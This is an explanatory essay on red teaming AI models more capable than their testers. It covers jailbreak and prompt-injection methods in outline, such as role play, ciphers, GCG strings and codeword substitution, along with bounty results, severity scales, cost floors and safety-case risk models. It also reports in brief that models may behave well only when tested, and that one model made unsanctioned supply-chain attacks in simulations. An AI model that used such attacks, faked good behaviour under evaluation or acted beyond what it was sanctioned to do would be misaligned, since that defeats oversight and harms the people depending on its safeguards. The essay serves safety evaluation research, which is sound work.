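# Red teaming AI models that are more capable than their testers

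## What red teaming is and why a more capable model makes it harder

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its failures before release, or before someone misuses it. When the system is an AI model, the attack consists mostly of writing. A tester sends the model some text, reads the reply, and revises the approach until the model does something its developer meant to prevent. Companies that build large AI models do this before release and cite the results when they argue that release is safe enough. Red teaming is harder when the model is more capable than its testers. They may never think of the input that would make it fail, and then it is hard to know how much their failed attempts show about the model's safety.

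### Who attacks, with what access, and what they look for

*STAR* (2024), a paper on testing language models, follows the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in defining red teaming as a structured process for probing AI systems for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes it from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, because red teamers can adapt to the system they are testing. Participants at a December 2024 workshop on AI testing, held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), acknowledged that the field had no best practices for red teaming. CSET (2025) also found people using the term interchangeably with capability elicitation, which means finding out how much a model can do. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, an in-house group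 at the developer of the Claude models, tests AI systems to learn "the full extent of their current capabilities". The difference matters because doing well on a capability test is not in itself a failure.

Developers employ some testers and recruit others for their expertise. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) mentions scientists who helped judge how well the company's o1 models could develop protocols for biology experiments. Anthropic gave two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, several versions of its safeguards to attack, and their testers found weaknesses both before and after release. There are also public contests, such as the one the security company Gray Swan relaunched in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray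 Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

Most testers see only the model's outputs. Some can also read its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. A few have the weights, the numbers set in training that make up the model. With the weights, a tester can retrain the model or compute which small change to an input would push it towards a bad answer. Ahmad and colleagues also describe a trade-off in when to test. Testing a version that doesn't have safeguards yet reveals the model's raw abilities, but the findings may be out of date by release. Testing the finished product shows the real safety profile, but only once users already have access to it.

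Testers most often look for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. Some of those safeguards are tendencies to refuse that the model learned in training. Others are safeguard classifiers, separate models that screen inputs, outputs or internal activity and block dangerous exchanges. Anthropic runs them alongside its Fable 5 model to stop dangerous uses in cybersecurity. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides hostile instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) gives the example of an instruction that tricks the model into uploading private data to an outside server.

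Red teaming requires deciding what counts as a finding. OpenAI asks its outside testers to record the input, the output, the kind of harm, and a risk level with their reasons for choosing it. For its automated attacks, the company defines in advance what the attacker controls in each scenario and what counts as success. Even a well-documented finding is limited, though. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that these exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, so they don't show whether a person could have acted on it or could have got just as far with a web search.

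Developers publish the results in a system card, a report released with a model that covers its abilities, risks and safety tests. The same results can serve as evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is structured similarly. One of its numbered claims is that severe and pervasive unknown misalignment is "very unlikely" in the company's models (misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend). That claim rests partly on the company's own assessment of its models' alignment. Any claim about undetected problems must depend at least partly on searches that found nothing.

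### From war games to language models

Red teaming began in the 1960s in US military simulations used to anticipate Soviet threats during the Cold War, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). A red team played the enemy and a blue team played the home side. Cybersecurity borrowed the term for skilled attackers who try to get into a particular network or building. CSET considers red teaming in cybersecurity fairly mature, but notes that its vocabulary fits AI badly. An intruder either gets into the network or doesn't, while people can disagree about whether a chatbot's answer was a failure.

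In 2016 Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after hostile users got it to send racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. The company had prepared for many types of abuse but had overlooked this one. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) opens with this case and describes using a language model as the attacker. Earlier researchers had also trained a model to write test cases, but it learned from some 50,000 handwritten examples, which Perez and colleagues wanted to avoid needing. They tested a chatbot version of Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also wrote the test questions, the chatbot answered them, and a smaller model flagged offensive replies.

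The method took little human effort. The researchers generated half a million distinct questions from a prompt that was little more than the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone. About 3.7% of the questions, 18,444 in all, drew offensive replies. The researchers then trained the attacking model by rewarding it for drawing such replies. At one setting, more than 40% of its questions succeeded, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had settled on asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Perez and colleagues cautioned that if no question had succeeded, that would have been evidence of low risk only "on the distribution of tested cases", and that a flawed classifier could miss offensive replies.

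Later that year, a group at Anthropic published a study of red teaming by humans. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 US crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant, try to make it behave badly, and rate their own success from 0 to 4. The crowdworkers produced 38,961 attacks, some 80% of which came from about 50 people, but they missed some kinds of attack. The researchers saw none that asked for malicious code, although the models had trained partly on Python code. Staff who probed the models informally also found that they could get harmful output by asking a model to play a malevolent character, a type of attack missing from the crowd's data.

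The answers were also hard to judge. Some workers asked for instructions for bombs or drugs, and the researchers could not tell whether those workers knew enough to evaluate the replies. People disagreed even on ordinary material. Three reviewers reread each of 1,000 transcripts, and their agreement with the original attacker was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reducing the ratings to yes or no and excluding the attacker's rating raised agreement only to 0.55.

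Red teaming has grown a great deal since then. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 8.5 million red-teaming conversations and 19 public contests. Developers now worry more about failures involving weapons and cyberattacks than about offensive jokes, and the targets include agents, which are models that act through software tools. The strongest attacks often come from automated red teaming, in which an AI model or a search program creates and refines the attacks. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red for this purpose. On a replica of an earlier prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red broke OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Anthropic runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders for jailbreaks, and in February 2026 it set a goal of having an in-house method at least as good as all the participants together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records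 the goal as complete in October.

### The argument from the limits of the tester

None of this removes the basic worry about a stronger model, which is a four-step argument whose last step follows from the first three.

1. Testers find only the failures that they can both produce and recognise.
2. What the testers can conceive limits both abilities.
3. A more capable model can have failures outside those limits.
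4. So when testers find no failure, it does not follow that there is none.

The 2022 crowdworkers illustrate that producing a failure and recognising one are different abilities. Nobody asked for malicious code, so no failure of that kind appeared. The crowdworkers may well have produced failures in chemistry that they could not identify. Researchers can measure both abilities at once by planting a known fault in a model and counting how often testers catch it. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can also keep testers from producing a failure, since a model that behaves well only during tests may give a harmless reply to an input that would otherwise expose the fault.

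The claim about conception is the weakest. Perez and colleagues did not write the invisibility question into their attacker, which found it through reinforcement learning. A search can reach inputs that no tester had in mind, and an attack on internal activations needs no input in words. If such methods work well enough, producing a failure will no longer depend on anyone's imagination. Recognizing a failure is harder to make independent of what people have thought of. The classifier that flagged Gopher's offensive replies was trained on conversations in which crowdworkers provoked chatbots, so it could have missed kinds of harm that did not appear in those conversations. Studies of whether automated search finds failures that people had not thought of bear directly on this step.

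A more capable model can have failures that its testers cannot find, partly because new abilities make new failures possible. For example, a model must be able to write software before it can write malicious software. Ahmad and colleagues expect people to need more knowledge to judge outputs as models reason better in specialised fields, and more effort to jailbreak them. In what looks like an early sign of this, Ganguli and colleagues found that among models trained with human feedback, larger ones were harder to red team, as measured by an automatic score for the worst reply in each conversation. But the models had been trained to raise that same score, and the attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. A falling success rate could mean that the larger model is safer or that the same testers have more trouble finding what is wrong with it. Experiments that vary the capability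 gap, the difference in general ability between attacker and target, measure how attack success changes with it, but their results are ambiguous in the same way.

A search that finds no failures may be reason to think a failure is less likely, and much less likely if the search was strong, but it doesn't prove that the model is safe. Estimates of undiscovered failures, calculations based on clean results, and developers' arguments for release all concern how much less likely a failure is.

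### Why a failure is easier to check than a clean result

Someone who could never have devised an attack can still check a report of it by running the attack again and watching what happens. OpenAI tried GPT-Red on an AI agent that manages a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red refined its approach on a simulated copy, then got the real agent to offer an expensive item for $0.50 and to cancel another customer's order. Devising this took a very strong attacker, but checking the discount only required looking at the price. A weaker tester can confirm a stronger attacker's finding as long as the tester can tell that the outcome is bad, which is easy with a price and much harder with a chemical protocol.

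A red-teaming exercise has a clean result when it finds no failure of the kind it looked for. Testers then have no failure to reproduce, so they can only repeat the search. Repeating a poor search on an unsafe model can give the same empty result as a good search on a safe one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists some factors that affect the outcome, including who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use.

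In one of Anthropic's bug bounties, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse. They found a severe jailbreak for one of eight test questions, weaker ones for three more, and none for the other four, according to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report. In Anthropic's wider comparison on biology, its automated system Anvil found more severe jailbreaks than the human testers in 23 of 24 test combinations and tied in the last. Anyone relying on the human testers alone would have thought the safeguards much stronger than they were.

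Using a better attacker does not remove the difficulty. GPT-Red could break nearly every earlier model, but OpenAI reports that only about one in 2,000 of its direct prompt injections succeed against the later GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so the figure is good evidence of how the model handles similar attacks but weaker evidence of how it would handle different kinds.

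Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a reproduced harmful output is strong evidence that the model can produce it, while a clean result is almost no evidence that it cannot if the output would be rare even from a model capable of it, however many trials were run. When the question is how often a common harm occurs, a clean run on a fairly large benchmark can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure, because an unsafe model would very probably have failed at least once. But some of the worst things a very capable model might do could be so rare that a clean run would be almost no evidence against them.

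## Deciding what the test must show before it starts

How much a clean result counts also depends on the claim it is meant to support. A developer might use the same exercise to argue that attackers with a certain amount of skill and money can't get past the safeguards, that the model lacks a dangerous ability, or that the model has no harmful tendency of its own. Suppose a team of experts spends two weeks trying to get a model's help with a biological weapon and gets none. That is fairly good evidence that the safeguards would stop attackers who are no better than the team. That claim can be true even if jailbreaks exist, as long as those attackers are unlikely to find them.

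The result is much weaker evidence about ability, because a model can know how to do something and still refuse. Even on a version without safeguards, a low score may come from the test rather than a lack of ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks improving one model's scaffold (the instructions and tools that let a model act as an agent), and its score on a set of cybersecurity tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points.

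The result is even weaker evidence about tendencies, because the experts asked for something harmful and a harmful tendency would show when nobody had asked. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people's systems depend on) more often than the company's earlier models did. Jailbreak attempts are a poor way to detect this tendency, since nobody had to persuade the model to attack.

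### Choosing the attacker, the access and the budget

A claim about safeguards applies to particular attackers, so the developer has to say who they are. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) does this for a hypothetical developer. The attacker is a novice with little or no experience in the relevant field and a budget of less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on the attempt.

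The red team then has to be at least as strong as that. Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that hires contractors with a record of getting past safeguards. The contractors can send the model any input, search the internet, buy jailbreaks on black markets, and learn as much about the safeguards as a novice could. They earn a bonus for succeeding and own no shares in the company, because shareholders might want the model released. The developer doesn't train the model on their attacks beyond the routine patching that would also happen after release. If a contractor does something that would get a real user banned, the search continues, but the developer adds the time needed to get a new account.

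The pass mark also has to be set before the test starts. Otherwise it's easy to explain away an awkward finding by saying the tester was unusually skilled or the jailbreak unusually narrow. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a disagreement over such a finding. Anthropic called a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 narrow, while US officials thought it serious enough to impose the restrictions that led Anthropic to suspend the model in June 2026.

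### No jailbreak, or no universal jailbreak

The strictest pass mark is that testers find no jailbreak, but probably no model would meet it if testers searched long enough. By the end of 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak (one method that works across a wide range of blocked requests) in every system it had tested. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt.

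A more lenient pass mark requires only that testers find no universal jailbreak, because someone building a weapon needs many answers and a trick that produces one of them is not much use. CNAS notes that in January 2026 Anthropic reported no universal jailbreaks after more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts against one of its defences, although testers did find narrower ones. That exercise would pass under this mark but fail under the stricter one.

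The test also needs a definition of a "universal" jailbreak. Anthropic has worried most about methods that extract detailed and accurate information for a majority of the questions in a field. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, sets the threshold at 75% of requests, so a method that worked on 60% would count as universal for Anthropic but not for FAR.AI. For some harms a narrow jailbreak is enough, and Clymer and colleagues concede that their argument is hard to make where an attacker could do serious damage with only a few requests.

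### Grading how bad a jailbreak is

Another option is to allow minor jailbreaks and fail the model only for serious ones. In early July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for this, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. Otherwise, assessors score it on four axes and add up the scores to get a level. They can then raise the level, for example if the jailbreak has no quick fix or has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it.

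*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of the company's examples. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is a CJS-4, and a database attack that anyone could copy from a common tutorial is a CJS-0.

CNAS had proposed its own four axes a few days earlier but gave no formula for combining them. The two sets overlap on three questions.

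| Question | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How much dangerous help does it unlock? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth of capability gain | Universality |
| How easily could others obtain it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much work does it take to turn it into an attack? | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| Does it work for one reply, a conversation, or a long task by an agent? | No separate axis | Depth |

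Depth matters because agents can do damage themselves. Resilient Cyber objects that Anthropic's scale ignores where the model is running. It argues that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's production systems than in a customer service chatbot. CNAS's depth axis covers part of this, but not which systems the model can reach.

A pass mark based on severity also needs a date, because severity depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw made public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it before then would have given attackers a capability no other tool offered. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behaviour would score zero. Scoring capability gain also requires someone who can judge whether an answer would speed up an expert.

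### Measuring effort in hours and dollars

A developer can also accept that jailbreaks exist and require that finding one take a minimum amount of effort, which AISI measures in expert hours. For two leading systems released six months apart, the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies (2025) reports that the time needed to jailbreak the latest models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. One model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, so a good result in biology doesn't show that a model is equally hard to jailbreak in other fields.

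Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". How long an attack takes depends on who is attacking and what they already know. The 10-minute attack was fast because it used a publicly known weakness that someone else had already found.

FAR.AI measures effort in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same 1,500 attacks on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. They built the attacks from 67 components, mostly adapted from public sources, that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red teamer put together the other 500. None of the attacks changed in response to what the model did.

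The researchers tested each attack in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To count as universal, an attack had to work on at least half of 8 harmful requests in an area, then on at least half of 24 others, and finally on at least 75% of the full set of 72. They treated the areas separately because people who build ransomware don't usually build bombs, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* explains.

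| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated floor about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated floor about $14,000 |

The conditions were nearly identical, but Timm and colleagues screened Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning setting and the other two models at a high one. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so if anything this made the two strongest models easier to attack.

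Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with about 6% of the random ones. The expert outperformed random search mostly where it had already done well, and Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise improved attacks on known weak points without revealing new ones. But the expert used the same 67 components as the program, which left little room to find a different kind of weakness.

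The $58 is what the researchers spent on Grok 4.5 divided by the number of jailbreaks they found. A real attacker needs only one, so they also estimated the cost to someone who tries attacks one at a time, quickly drops the weak ones and stops at the first that proves universal. Excluding biology, where no attack succeeded, this cost was $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the area, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both measures put the models in the same order, but they rank the areas differently. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary, lists cyber as Grok 4.5's cheapest area, at $24, while on the second measure it is the most expensive of the four. This may be partly because the second measure discounts near-duplicates.

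### What the $14,000 floor means

When an attack never succeeds, testers can't directly calculate the average cost of a success. Timm and colleagues instead use the rule of three, which says that if *n* independent attempts all fail, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 failures, for example, the rate is probably below 0.3%, so an attacker drawing from the same pool would need more than 330 attacks on average. Combining this sort of estimate with the cost of testing each attack gives a floor of about $14,200 on the average cost of a success, though a lucky attacker could pay less.

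The floor reflects how much the researchers searched more than how strong a model is. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have the same floor in every area, and Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro share it in biology. The true costs could be very different.

Grading errors add to the uncertainty. When people checked 600 replies, they found that the automatic graders had missed 24% of successful jailbreaks overall and a third of those in biology. At the biology rate, even a perfect jailbreak would score 67%, below the 75% mark. The miss rate is probably lower for the strongest attacks, since many attacks passed in explosives despite a miss rate of 27% there. Still, the clean results in biology are less certain than those in cyber, where the graders missed 11%.

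The biggest omission is attacks that adapt to the target. AISI spent about $330 on one such attack and found a universal jailbreak for an earlier set of Anthropic's classifiers. CNAS, citing Anthropic's report on Fable 5, adds that AISI developed a jailbreak for that model within hours. Anthropic strengthened the model's classifiers before FAR.AI tested it, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that $14,000 is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker would pay. In its summary, FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". A model that fails it can be broken by cheap, widely known methods.

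The leaderboard is also relevant to only one of the three claims. When Timm and colleagues sent their requests without a jailbreak, Anthropic's system blocked every one before Fable 5 had generated a reply. This result is evidence about the filters, but hardly any evidence about what the model knows or would do on its own.

### Turning effort into an estimate of risk

Effort measured in hours or dollars doesn't settle whether a model is safe enough to release. Clymer and colleagues convert effort into expected harm in several steps. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask. Each red teamer tries to get the model to answer them, and the developer plots the number answered against the time spent evading safeguards. Extending these curves beyond the test gives E(r), the time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests.

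Experts also estimate the number of attempts per year (a), the average damage if one succeeds (D), how long attackers persist (the distribution f), and the chance p(t) that someone who works for time t succeeds with an unprotected model. The yearly risk from an unprotected model is then

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Safeguards lower the risk by slowing attackers down. If an attacker makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them. Writing s for the chance of success against the protected model,

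s(r/Q + E(r)) = p(r/Q)

Suppose a novice makes 10 requests a day and needs 300, which takes 30 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice doesn't reach the same chance of success until day 90 instead of day 30, and many novices will have given up by then. The developer recalculates the risk with s in place of p, subtracts the risk that would exist without the model, and compares the difference with a limit.

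After release, the red team keeps testing, and the developer promises to fix any problem within a month of seeing the risk rise towards the limit. In one simulation with made-up inputs, the risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared.

The argument also depends on the other two claims, that the model can't cause large-scale harm except by helping novices in one particular way, and that it behaves in tests as it does in use. One reason Clymer and colleagues give for the second claim is that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. That reason gets weaker as models become more capable.

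Many of the inputs are also guesses. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated the risk factors in one scenario over two rounds, with a discussion in between, and their confidence varied widely. If a or D is wrong by a factor of ten, the risk estimate is off by the same factor. But a developer knows that these numbers are uncertain and can choose pessimistic ones.

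The weakest step is probably the estimate of E(r), because the test results may give no sign that it is wrong. If the red team gets no requests answered, the curve stays at zero and the developer has to guess where it would have risen. A single universal jailbreak can also make every later request almost effortless. If the novice in the example could learn one in a day, day 90 would become day 31. A red team that is better than the novices may still underestimate them, since a novice can copy a method from someone better than the red team. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the team watch for jailbreaks that people publish or sell, but the team could miss a method that circulates privately, and then the one-month deadline would never start. A floor like FAR.AI's also wouldn't rule out success by their novice, who may have up to $30,000 to spend. Ruling that out would take roughly twice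 as many failed attacks, and the result would still cover only the kinds of attacks FAR.AI tried.

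## What human red teams find and what they miss

A human red team can search only a small part of what users might type, and the developer largely decides which part when it recruits and briefs the team. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized natural science, cybersecurity and the risk of a model acting on its own to gain power. For its image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misinformation and biased pictures. Ahmad and colleagues explain that OpenAI's staff usually choose the areas first, because they have seen early test results, and outside experts then narrow or widen the choice. An area that neither group thinks of probably goes untested. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) adds that most testing is in English and that most employees who do it know little about other cultures, history, law or ethics.

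What testers find also depends on how they access the model. Testers who can call it from a program can send thousands of variations of a prompt. A chat window encourages them to explore as ordinary users would, while a data-labelling form steers them towards set tasks.

### How instructions change the results

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual, and identified 13 ways their instructions differed. Some instructions told people to make the AI behave badly, while others named one risk and listed its subcategories. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Even two weeks may be too short, since that is about 80 hours of full-time work. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a universal jailbreak of one Anthropic safeguard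 that took 100 hours to find.

To measure how much the wording matters, Feffer and colleagues took the instructions from five real exercises with human testers and had a language model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only the category, the middle one named loss of life, and the most specific asked about making a particular poison. A small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote and refined 100 attacks for each version and tried them on five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Another model judged the replies.

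| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / in some detail / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The averages hide differences between kinds of harm. Very specific instructions worked best for psychological harm but worst for the other two kinds. Against GLM-5.2, the largest target, naming a specific physical harm cut the success rate from 13.9% to 5.3%, probably because the model refuses when asked openly about poisons. Switching to another kind of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as switching to another target model (1.31). So if a red team finds few problems, its instructions may be part of the reason, along with the model.

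The attackers in this experiment were AI models, and people might respond differently to the same wording. The evidence on examples and definitions is also weaker than the rest. Some of the five original sets included them and others didn't, so another difference between the sets could explain the gap. Feffer and colleagues got the same main patterns when they used a more advanced model as attacker and as target.

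### Pressure from inside the company

Managers can narrow a search further. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming for generative AI or worked closely with it. More than half had less than a year's experience. One was on a team of four that checked a social media platform's comment bot against keyword lists and discussed nothing beyond them. Another tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms.

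Testing usually started late. Eleven interviewees said it began after the software was built, when a serious finding would mean expensive changes. On the fifth day of one exercise, a manager hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. In another, testers got into the back end of a weather forecasting system, and company leaders ordered them to stop. One interviewee thought that testers who worked closely with developers, and so knew how a model had been trained, looked for faults where that knowledge led them to expect some and became less creative.

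Ren and colleagues recruited many of their interviewees through personal contacts, so the study can't show how common these pressures are. But the pressures would be hard to spot in a published result, because a team that stops early because its manager wants it to and a team that runs out of ideas can both report that they found nothing more.

### Four limits on human testers

Even a well-briefed and independent team will miss some effective inputs because no person would write them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) includes an attack called GCG among the common universal jailbreaks. In GCG, a program uses a model's weights to choose a string of characters that looks like nonsense but makes the model more likely to comply. Red teams can largely overcome this limit with search programs, but these need access to the weights or a great many attempts.

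Testers may also lack a concept they need. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees worked on an AI therapist that psychologists had helped to train and test. The psychologists knew the standard questionnaires, but not how people would react to getting them from an AI, and users were often confused or dissatisfied. An AI attacker can help when it covers subjects the testers don't know, such as another language or a branch of chemistry. It helps less when nobody has the concept, because people usually still choose which harms to look for. Another interviewee argued that automated tools need human experts to supply the first examples in any new field.

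A third difficulty is that people can't try every possible attack or every long sequence of messages. Trying every combination of FAR.AI's attack components, at one a minute around the clock, would take one person about 190 years. Tools help a great deal, though they can't try everything either. One interviewee needed large amounts of convincing misinformation for a test, so he had ChatGPT rewrite each item many times, and his whole team adopted the method.

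Finally, a failure can go unrecognised. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who got a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". The attacker who arranged the code can understand the reply, but a reviewer who sees only the reply may not. Anthropic had been using separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. After it switched to a single classifier that reads the question and answer together, testers found about 9 serious vulnerabilities per million queries, down from about 19.

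That helps when the question reveals the code, but it doesn't help a tester who can read the answer and can't tell whether the chemistry is right. Anthropic therefore has a model grade each answer by comparing it with answers from a version of the model without safeguards. Testers then don't have to judge the chemistry, but the grader could miss a dangerous method that the comparison answers don't contain.

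### The tests of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Some of the largest published human red-teaming tests were of Constitutional Classifiers, a family of safeguard classifiers that Anthropic trains on examples a model writes from a list of what is allowed and forbidden. In three of these tests, participants looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to every question in a fixed set.

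| | Prototype bounty | Public demo, February 2025 | Bounty reported in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | About 4,700 hours by 183 active participants | About 3,700 hours and 300,000 chats by 339 participants | About 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts |
| Questions | 10 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 8 on chemical weapons | 8 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
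| Rewards | Up to $15,000 per report; $95,000 paid in total | $55,000 paid to four winners | Up to $35,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The prototype was unrealistically strict, blocking about 44% of ordinary traffic. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model, though nine answered more than six. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports mostly exploited the grading. Some produced very long replies that were likely to mention something on the grader's list, and others turned the question into a more innocent one. The scores therefore probably overstate how much dangerous help the participants got. But participants were paid more for each question they answered, and half the detail was enough to get paid, so they had little reason to look for an attack that gave full detail.

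Sharma and colleagues' count of zero universal jailbreaks also excludes a report that at first looked like one. It depended on a software bug that let through up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after a classifier had flagged the reply. They didn't count it because the classifier had worked, but a real attacker could have used the same bug.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days of the public demo, so a five-day demo would have recorded no complete success. Four participants got past all eight on the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. On the third day, Anthropic had added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to finish and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak, and it later decided to pay the other two finishers as well. The demo was easier than a real attack because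 an automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout.

For the test reported in January 2026, Anthropic raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks and lowered them for narrower ones. It also gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. Participants found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. But a jailbreak counted as universal only if it got the model to answer all eight questions, while a serious vulnerability required at least six. Six out of eight would count as universal under FAR.AI's threshold, and under the majority definition that Cunningham and colleagues give early in their paper. Simon Willison, a software developer, had objected similarly to the prototype bounty, arguing that a jailbreak for only some of the questions would still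 reveal worrying gaps.

It's also unclear how much stronger this system was than the version before it. Testers had found five serious vulnerabilities in the earlier version in 569,000 queries. At that rate, they would be expected to find one or two in 198,000 attempts, so finding one is weak evidence of an improvement. The bounty on the earlier version had found no universal jailbreak either, but experts working outside the bounty did find some, with a lot of effort and automated tools. A bounty that finds no universal jailbreak therefore doesn't show that skilled attackers can't find one.

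### What people still contribute

These tests also provide some of the best evidence for using people. Anthropic ran thousands of synthetic jailbreak prompts against an updated version of the classifiers, and fewer than 5% succeeded. No single technique got answers to all ten test questions, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign that the classifiers also protected against universal jailbreaks. Then a team in the public demo found a universal jailbreak within a week. The comparison is somewhat unfair to automation, because the people could adapt their attacks while the synthetic prompts were fixed. Automated attackers can now adapt too. 智东西 reports that Anthropic's Anvil found its first substantial leak of a model's reasoning after 435 requests, compared with about 102,200 for human experts.

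People can also notice a problem before anyone has written a test for it. OpenAI's outside testers found that GPT-4o sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice. Other testers got sexual images out of DALL-E with "visual synonyms", innocent descriptions of things that look like what the filter is meant to block. OpenAI then strengthened its defences and, for GPT-4o, built automatic checks for the voice problem the testers had found.

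Experienced testers can apply skills learned on one model to the next. The successful methods in the public demo included ciphers, role play and harmless substitutes for dangerous words, and participants in the prototype bounty had used similar techniques. Individual prompts transfer less well. None of the successful attacks on the prototype used the best-known universal jailbreaks, which work on models without classifiers. Testers who understand why a trick worked can adapt it, but this has limits, as FAR.AI's expert found with the two strongest models.

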